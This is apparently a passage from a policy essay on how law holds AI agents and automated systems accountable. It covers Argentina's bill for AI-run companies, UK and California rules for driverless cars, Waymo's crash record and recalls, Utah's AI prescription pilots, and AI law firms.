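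Milei's point about assets is stronger, but it doesn't require taking people out of the company. A company that uses an agent already has assets, and Moffatt was paid from them. Milei's proposal would help only with agents that would otherwise have no company behind them. Steven Boykey Sidley argues in Daily Maverick that such agents are coming anyway, and that if an unnamed agent empties someone's account, there is nobody to summon or fine, so personhood would be a "leash". That may be true of agents whose makers register them, but a fraudster has no reason to register one.

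Harari's picture of ordinary companies may also be too favourable. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) objects that companies already operate as non-human intelligences, pursuing profit whatever the damage to people. This is partly true, but the people inside a company can refuse an order, warn the press or resign. A company run entirely by agents would lose that protection unless the agents' developers had trained them to do something similar.

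The bill was less radical than the argument about it, because the company, not the computer program, would become a legal person and answer for damage with its own assets. Reports differ on how much human involvement the original text required. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* describes a requirement for a human administrator, while iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the text as allowing boards made up of AI agents.

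El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August the government's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced an amendment that would make a person or another legal entity responsible for each automated company. If that entity is another company, someone will still have to find the people who run it. The bill was still in committee in late September. Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* quotes the lawyer Pablo Serdán, who thinks even a named person would be hard to hold responsible, because someone would have to prove fault or intent when algorithms had made the decisions. The academic proposal behind the bill included insurance, an off switch and a human committee that would share liability, but critics complain that the bill does not specify them.

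### Checks beforehand when punishment does less

If only people and companies can answer for an agent, it is sensible to place few checks on the agent itself when the possible losses are small. The company pays for the damage, so it has a reason to supervise the agent, and it knows its own business better than a regulator does. Air Canada can easily afford C$812.02, but the prospect of many similar claims gives it a reason to correct its chatbot.

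The argument fails when the company cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would prevent it. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company with assets of $500,000 cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and it saves $15,000 a year on average by going without the safeguard. A larger fine would not change its decision, because it could not pay the fine. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

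A clerk could not pay $10 million either. But a court can send her to prison, and her employer can rely on her conscience and her wish to keep her job. These restraints don't depend on how much money she has, and an agent has no dependable equivalent. Prosecutors could still charge a manager who used an agent to commit a crime, but if the agent's act surprised everyone, they may have nobody to charge.

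Kolt quotes two legal scholars, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who observed that the law punishes bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. This works because the threat of prison deters most people. If it didn't, banks would have to search customers at the door. The threat doesn't deter an agent, which is a reason for more checks before it acts. Being able to withdraw every copy of an agent partly makes up for the lack of deterrence, because it can stop a fault from continuing, but it can't prevent the harm done before the withdrawal.

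How much extra checking an agent needs depends on whether someone could repair the damage afterwards. A company that can refund a mistaken payment might reasonably let its agent make small payments without approval. If the agent could move more money than the company owns, a hard limit or compulsory insurance would protect suppliers better than a large fine. For harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked medical record, the check has to come before the agent acts.

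## Driverless cars and the standard of a competent human driver

A fatal car crash is another harm that nobody can undo, which is partly why governments make people pass a test before they drive alone. Driverless cars now do the same job on public roads. They are the fullest legal test of the *same result* reading of comparable oversight, because lawmakers have had to decide how safe the cars must be compared with licensed drivers. Crash records also show how safe at least one company's cars are compared with human drivers.

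### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, after a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain. The transport secretary must authorise a car before it may drive itself without a person monitoring it. The car must pass a "self-driving test", meaning it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In applying the test, the secretary must consider a statement of safety principles. The *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) give the statement's aim as a level of safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers". British law already holds people to nearly the same standard, since a driver who falls below it can be convicted of careless driving.

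According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, and whether it needs a person on board who can take over. It also names a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, as the "authorised self-driving entity". Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* describes this company as generally responsible for ensuring the car continues to pass the test. If the car commits any traffic infraction, the government can suspend, change or withdraw the authorisation, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*.

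The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom prosecutors cannot charge for the way the car drives itself. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this immunity covers the car's use of its lights and signals but not the person's condition or qualifications, so it doesn't protect someone who is drunk. If the car causes a problem and then hands back control, the person stays protected unless their own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Parliament has therefore dealt with much of what Elish called the moral crumple zone, at least in criminal law. Insurers compensate people whom the car injures, and the government can order the responsible company to provide redress even for "annoyance", as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes.

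When a car travels with nobody in charge on board, the Act requires a licensed operator to detect and resolve problems during the journey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024). The operator may be the authorised company or a different one, so a taxi driver's duties pass either to one company in two roles or to two companies.

Most of this system does not operate yet. The government published draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 and took comments until September. It expects to complete the framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May. However, Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxis on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver.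 Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that nobody had yet used the driverless permit scheme.

The draft principles hold automated cars to the standard of careful and competent drivers, not a higher one. They contain no target such as "30% fewer crashes than people". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that trials in Britain will be too small to show whether a car has met such a target, and that crash figures arrive only after the car is on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, including obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' framework to assess such behaviour in automated cars. A law that requires these cars to match the results of competent human drivers will therefore rely at first on rules close to those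 for people, and the government will report each year on whether the cars have achieved those results.

### California's permits and notices

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses human drivers, also decides which companies may run driverless cars. A company needs permission for three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require 50,000 miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these requirements, along with training and licensing standards for staff who assist the cars remotely.

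Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence of whether a driverless car is safer or less safe than a person. Average drivers in the areas where Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so one of them would have roughly an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without any.

Driving 50,000 test miles would expose a terrible driver, though. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried out an independent driving test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, it would crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles. But to tell a good system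 from an average one, the DMV has to depend on the safety case and on what happens after the cars enter service.

California police can ticket a person who runs a red light, but until 1 July 2026 they had no equivalent for a car without a driver. They can now issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

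The notice carries no fine, as the motoring site WheelFront points out. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV investigates, decides what the company must correct, and can act against the permit if the company fails to do so. This is a reasonable substitute for a ticket, because a few hundred dollars would mean nothing to Waymo's owner, Alphabet, whereas losing the permit would take all of Waymo's cars in the state off the road. A notice can also improve more driving than a ticket to one person, because it can lead to a software change in every car.

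A sanction that severe might be hard to use, since it would strand passengers and punish a whole fleet for a few mistakes. The April rules let the DMV impose smaller sanctions by limiting how many cars a company runs, where they go, how fast they drive and in what weather.

### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the following comparison with human drivers.

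| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where average drivers would have been in about 58. The count includes crashes that were other people's fault.

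The comparison group is everyone, sober or not, who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas on streets other than freeways. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues built the benchmark from police records, and Waymo weights it towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the human figure for injuries is adjusted upwards, but the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not. The cities get little or no snow. Waymo also acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to judge its effect on deaths specifically.

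An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes and varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

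The finding has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the types of crashes automated cars have, reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes when Waymo had driven only 7.1 million miles. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on these streets.

However, this evidence covers only one company. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo's competitors do not volunteer their mileage as Waymo does, so the IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

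### The recall over stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on to let it through. The update put the same error into 3,067 vehicles.

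Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected cars. The process took eight weeks and did not require retraining each driver separately, as it would have with human drivers. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions when it filed the recall in December.

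But cameras on Austin's school buses recorded more violations after the update, and the school district asked Waymo to stop driving there during the hours when children use the buses, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

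At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

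NHTSA's inquiry a year after the update shows that a company can change the software in every car and still not know whether it has solved the problem.

### Average, careful or exceptional drivers

The five other vehicles in Austin show why it matters which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer believes its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. They may be safer than the average driver, but a careful driver would have stayed behind the stop arm.

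The Law Commissions considered three standards for automated cars: safer overall than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. Everyone they consulted wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The average is the lowest standard because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is also the easiest to measure. Police records can show how many crashes involved a drunk driver, but nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

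For Waymo this gap may not matter much. Its injury-crash rate is 18% of the average, so careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as average drivers to beat it. That is unlikely because careful drivers still get hit by careless ones. The choice of standard would matter far more for a company whose cars crashed 20% less often than average. Those cars would pass the lowest standard but might still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

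Waymo compares its cars with an attentive driver in simulations of single events. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates, using a model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

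This comparison is useful, but it takes as given the situation the car was already in. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked SUV outside a school might have been going slower than 17 mph. NHTSA's investigation covers both how the cars are meant to behave around schools and what this one did after the impact.

An even higher standard is possible. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Participants in British government workshops suggested the advanced driving exam as the standard. Either would be easier to use than "the best driver", since examiners already know what they expect from candidates.

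No single standard settles what to do about a car that is safer overall but sometimes fails in strange ways. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it (NHTSA (2026)). Another recall covered cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA (2026)). People also make both mistakes, but it is hard to imagine a sober person stopping for a school bus and then driving past it to be polite.

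The human average is irrelevant if the company can correct a fault cheaply, because a car that has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but a fault in how it handles buses is still worse than the same car without the fault. The average matters when no correction is ready and the alternative is to take the cars off the road. By Waymo's figures, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles that passengers travelled with average human drivers instead. Suspending the whole fleet over violations that had caused no collisions would probably have done more harm than good.

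A narrower restriction can avoid most of that loss. While Waymo was fixing the two later faults, it kept its cars out of more kinds of bad weather and restricted freeway driving. Austin similarly asked Waymo to keep its cars away during school runs, which would have protected the children who bore the extra risk and gained little from fewer crashes elsewhere in the city. The British draft includes a principle against any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

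### The cost of waiting for better cars

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of assumptions, allowing them earlier saved more lives. Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

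Suppose a city has 1,000 serious crashes a year, and driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than people would prevent 10 crashes a year. If the city waits five years for cars that are 90% safer, it will have 50 crashes that the early cars would have prevented. The wait gains nothing if the early cars would have become just as good by then.

The last condition matters most, because a shocking accident with an early car might lead the city to ban driverless cars. If the ban delayed the better cars by a year, the early start would have prevented 50 crashes, while the delay would allow 90 that the better cars would have prevented. But experience on the road might speed up improvement, which would favour an early start. In 2017 nobody had enough data to say which effect would be larger.

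Many people who responded to the British government's call for evidence thought that machines that don't get tired or distracted should have to do better than match a careful and competent driver. A survey by DG Cities, an urban innovation consultancy, also found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. A margin above the human standard would leave some room for errors that many cars share. Pedestrians have another reason to want one, since they share the risk without having chosen to ride.

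Companies replied that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent, and that the planned UN regulation on automated driving, which may take effect in early 2027, uses the same level. The government accepted this and expects a stricter standard to delay the safety benefits. The government's case is sound for cars like Waymo's, which are already far safer than average. It is weaker for a new company with little mileage, whose car may be judged careful and competent but later prove unsafe. The yearly monitoring will have to identify such a car, and California's limits on fleet size would reduce the damage until then.

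Demanding perfection would be a mistake. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. Philosophers had the same dispute over double standards for machines' explanations, but the harm from a double standard is easier to count with cars, because it includes the injuries human drivers cause while driverless cars wait for approval.

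### Why office work is harder to measure

Driving suits the *same result* reading unusually well. A mile is a natural unit of work, and millions of people drive the same streets as driverless cars. Most of the harm happens within seconds and leaves evidence in police reports, insurance claims and hospital records. Some facts about a crash, such as whether an airbag went off, can be established without expert judgement.

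Even so, the comparison took a lot of work. The IIHS researchers first removed about a quarter of the reported crashes, including some in which no real crash had occurred. They then had to judge which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and chose 22% of them.

Preparing payments is probably the office task closest to driving. A company can count wrong payments per 1,000 invoices and compare its agent with its clerks, if it has kept records of the clerks' mistakes. Legal advice has no standard unit of work, as driving has the mile. One question may take five minutes and another a month, and two good lawyers may disagree about whether an answer was wrong. The Remote Labor Index uses expert judges to avoid this problem, but expert review is expensive and covers only faults the experts can see at the time.

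Crash statistics would also have missed the school bus fault, because no car hit anyone. Austin knew about it because its buses carry cameras that record every vehicle passing an extended stop arm, whether or not a person is driving. Few offices have a similar way to record near misses by their staff or their agents.

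## Licensing AI systems in medicine and law

Mistakes by doctors and lawyers are hard to count, so governments mostly check the people themselves, through exams, supervised work and licensing. Some health policy researchers want AI systems to go through the same steps. Regulators in Utah and England have already let AI do work that normally requires a licensed professional, but neither has licensed the AI itself.

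### Examining an AI system like a doctor

The main proposal comes from Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They think the current American system suits older kinds of AI better than language models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical software as a device, like a pacemaker. The maker specifies what the software is for and shows that it does this well enough. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks. The method works well for a program that classifies spots on lung scans, because testers can collect scans with known diagnoses and count the right answers.

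One language model might interpret a blood test, choose a dose of antibiotics and advise a patient on diabetes, and testers can't list in advance everything people will ask it to do. Device approval also works best for a product with one manufacturer. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that one company may build the model, a second adapt it for medicine and a third add tools to it, with no clear rule about which of them answers to the regulator. Bressman (2026) reports in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model (one that produces text or images) by April 2026.

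Under the proposal, an AI system would first take tests of particular skills, which Bressman and his co-authors compare to doctors' national board exams. It would then work under supervision in health systems with AI expertise, as a newly qualified doctor does during residency. The licence would list what the system may do, for which patients, and how independently. Each hospital could set tighter limits, just as it decides which operations a surgeon may perform there, and could switch the system off. Every year the developer would rerun updated tests and report how the system had performed with patients. A board would hear complaints and could order corrections, put the system on probation, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would also publish a list of disciplined models.

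CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* explains that the developer would receive the licence for its base model. A new federal board would ideally run the scheme, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle discipline.

Licensing doesn't remove the difficulty that the FDA has with general-purpose models, because examiners would still have to choose what to test. It reduces the difficulty by approving one function at a time, with more supervision for riskier functions. The bigger change comes after approval, because licensing depends on someone continuing to check the system.

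The exam is the weakest part of the comparison with doctors, and Bressman himself no longer regards passing a board-style exam as meaningful for AI. A person who can pass one can almost certainly also notice that a patient has given two different ages, but a model may pass and still invent a test result or give in to a patient who insists on the wrong drug. Hill similarly argued that examiners can test a small part of what a person knows and assume the rest because they know what people are like. For an AI system, much more of the evidence would have to come from the supervised work.

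### What the replies leave open

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) responded to the proposal in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They called the idea "a clever thought experiment" and liked its flexibility. They agreed that generative models can make errors like a person's, through missing knowledge or poor judgement. But they expected some central regulation to remain necessary, because someone would have to assess each model's particular dangers before it treated anyone. They also doubted whether licensing bodies could build enough expertise in AI.

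Utah's experience supports that doubt. In June 2026, staff of the Federation of State Medical Boards told Utah's medical board that the federation's guidance covered AI as a tool for clinicians but not AI that works autonomously, according to the board's minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

Rittenberg and her colleagues also regarded liability as unresolved. Bressman and his co-authors had suggested that the supervising clinician and the hospital should be liable for riskier functions, and the developer for safer ones that the AI performs more independently. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* expects this division to make AI insurance workable. The division could also give developers a reason to prefer a licence that keeps a doctor nominally in charge, since the doctor and the hospital would then pay for mistakes. A doctor with too little time to check the AI's work would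 be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

The researchers Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Zeke Emanuel support licensing for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. The Institute of Medicine of Chicago's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning that a shortage of doctors is creating urgent demand for such systems. The shortage is a reason to decide quickly how to test them, but it doesn't make a weak test more reliable.

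### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company during a limited trial. Its first medical trial is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025.

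A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The AI compares the photograph with a database of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The AI may renew 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

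Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. This resembles the supervised stage of the licensing proposal, but Utah did not require an independent exam first. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pre-launch evidence limited. Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

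Utah lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions without a license. For a year, with one possible extension, the state has agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice while the AI renews prescriptions within the agreement. It has also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals. The state can end the agreement at any time, and patients keep their right to sue. Federal law is less settled. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Bressman thinks this use of AI meets the FDA's own definition of a device, but the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

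The right to sue Doctronic was uncertain because its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet the company had bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a doctor's standard. In May 2026 the state proposed that Doctronic remove the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals in the pilot.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

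The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. A second doctor might also have questioned some that the first had approved. The sample was small, and the doctors worked with Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. Yesil (2026) adds in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement with doctors shows the AI followed the same protocol but doesn't show that patients avoided harm from their drugs.

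The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that the disagreements carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, which the state thinks are unlikely to harm ordinary users.

On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a Utah pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Starting a treatment normally involves more judgement than renewing one, but the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, doctors review prescriptions after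 the AI issues them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

### What a few hundred clean cases can prove

Suppose Nolla's doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple rule:

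*upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20. The table applies the rule to the pilots, counting one prescription per patient.

| Cases with no serious error | Error rate they cannot rule out | Serious errors in 100,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, approval beforehand) | 3% | 3,000 |
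| 250 (Doctronic, approval beforehand) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 (Nolla, both review stages) | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, both review stages) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These figures are upper limits, and the AI's true error rate may be far lower. But a state that wanted to rule out a rate above one serious error in 10,000 prescriptions would need about 30,000 prescriptions with no serious errors. One serious error among the first 100 would raise the upper limit from 3% to almost 5%.

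The rule also assumes that the reviewing doctor recognises every serious error. If she misses half of them, the upper bounds double. The reviewed cases must also resemble the later ones. Doctronic's first 250 patients, spread over 192 drugs, would average only 1.3 cases per drug, so a rare but risky drug might not come up at all. Becker's Hospital Review reported a stricter plan, in which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes on the agreed list, but the agreement requires review of only the first 250 patients overall.

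A new doctor's first 250 prescription renewals would prove as little as an AI system's if they were the only evidence. But her supervisors also know much about how people with her training behave, and any bad habit she has affects only her own patients. One AI system could repeat the same fault in renewals across a whole state, which is a good reason to require more reviewed cases from it than from a doctor.

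Random sampling afterward is good at finding common faults but often misses rare ones. If the AI makes ten serious errors in a month and doctors review 5% of its renewals, they have a 60% chance of seeing none of the errors. Reviewing 10% lowers that chance only to 35%. Checking risky drugs more often would help more. In May the state proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, with a doctor's visit at about 90 days. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

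### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because a doctor has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works.

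The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, that the board's role was advisory, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval was a fair reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it didn't answer the objection to the later phases, when a renewal would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw it.

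The board compared the AI with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient each time, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared it with what often happens in practice. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical records before renewing a prescription. It observed that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can issue emergency refills using only the pharmacy's records. Requiring full records would therefore hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill don't meet. It would also exclude many of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no regular doctor.

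The office acknowledged that this argument has limits, since an emergency doctor without records can at least examine the patient, and missing records matter most in long-term illness. It settled on a compromise in which Doctronic would recommend that patients share their records or have a free video appointment, and would ask why if they declined.

Regulators must choose whether to compare an AI system with the average doctor or a careful one, as lawmakers had to choose between average and careful drivers when judging driverless cars. Crash records at least showed how the average driver performed. For prescription renewals, the office acknowledged that precise national data on how thoroughly doctors review them are limited, so nobody can yet tell whether Doctronic does better or worse than ordinary practice. Automatic renewal may also do harm that an error count would miss. Stanford Law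 School notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in for a check-up, and an automatic renewal removes that opportunity.

The state and the board have since formed a working group. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, the State of Utah asks for the board's help with about 40 new pilot proposals. The slides list physician-style licensing as one of four long-term options. Under that option, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, and the AI would then complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

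### Law firms run by AI and New York's chatbot bill

England has allowed AI to do work in a licensed profession by authorising a firm that uses it. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved Garfield.Law, the first firm to offer regulated legal services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts, initially of up to £10,000, through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Before approving the firm, the SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect clients' information and avoid conflicts of interest. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance.

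The SRA also relied on limits to what the system does. It cannot suggest past court decisions to cite, because language models sometimes invent them, and it takes each step only after the client approves it. A client can catch a wrong amount or a misspelt name, but a shopkeeper who uses Garfield because she doesn't know the law is unlikely to spot a legal mistake. She depends on the solicitors and the insurance to protect her from legal mistakes. Because the firm began with small debts, even a serious mistake should cost a client a limited amount.

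A New York bill, S7263, would instead discourage letting chatbots give professional advice at all. It would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable when the chatbot gives substantive advice that an unlicensed person may not give, in fields including medicine, law, dentistry and psychology. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a separate developer that only licenses the technology to the proprietor. Users could sue for the damage they suffered, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. A proprietor could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

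The bill has not become law. A Senate committee approved it in March 2026, but it went to the Rules Committee on 5 June, as LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows, and was still there in September. If it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends in December, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Garfield had to satisfy a regulator before it could advise anyone. S7263 would not create a similar approval process, so the law would treat a chatbot that gave better advice than most lawyers the same as a bad one until somebody suffered a loss. The bill's scope is also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. Explaining what an eviction notice means is probably information, and telling a tenant to ignore one is probably advice,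 but many useful answers fall between the two.

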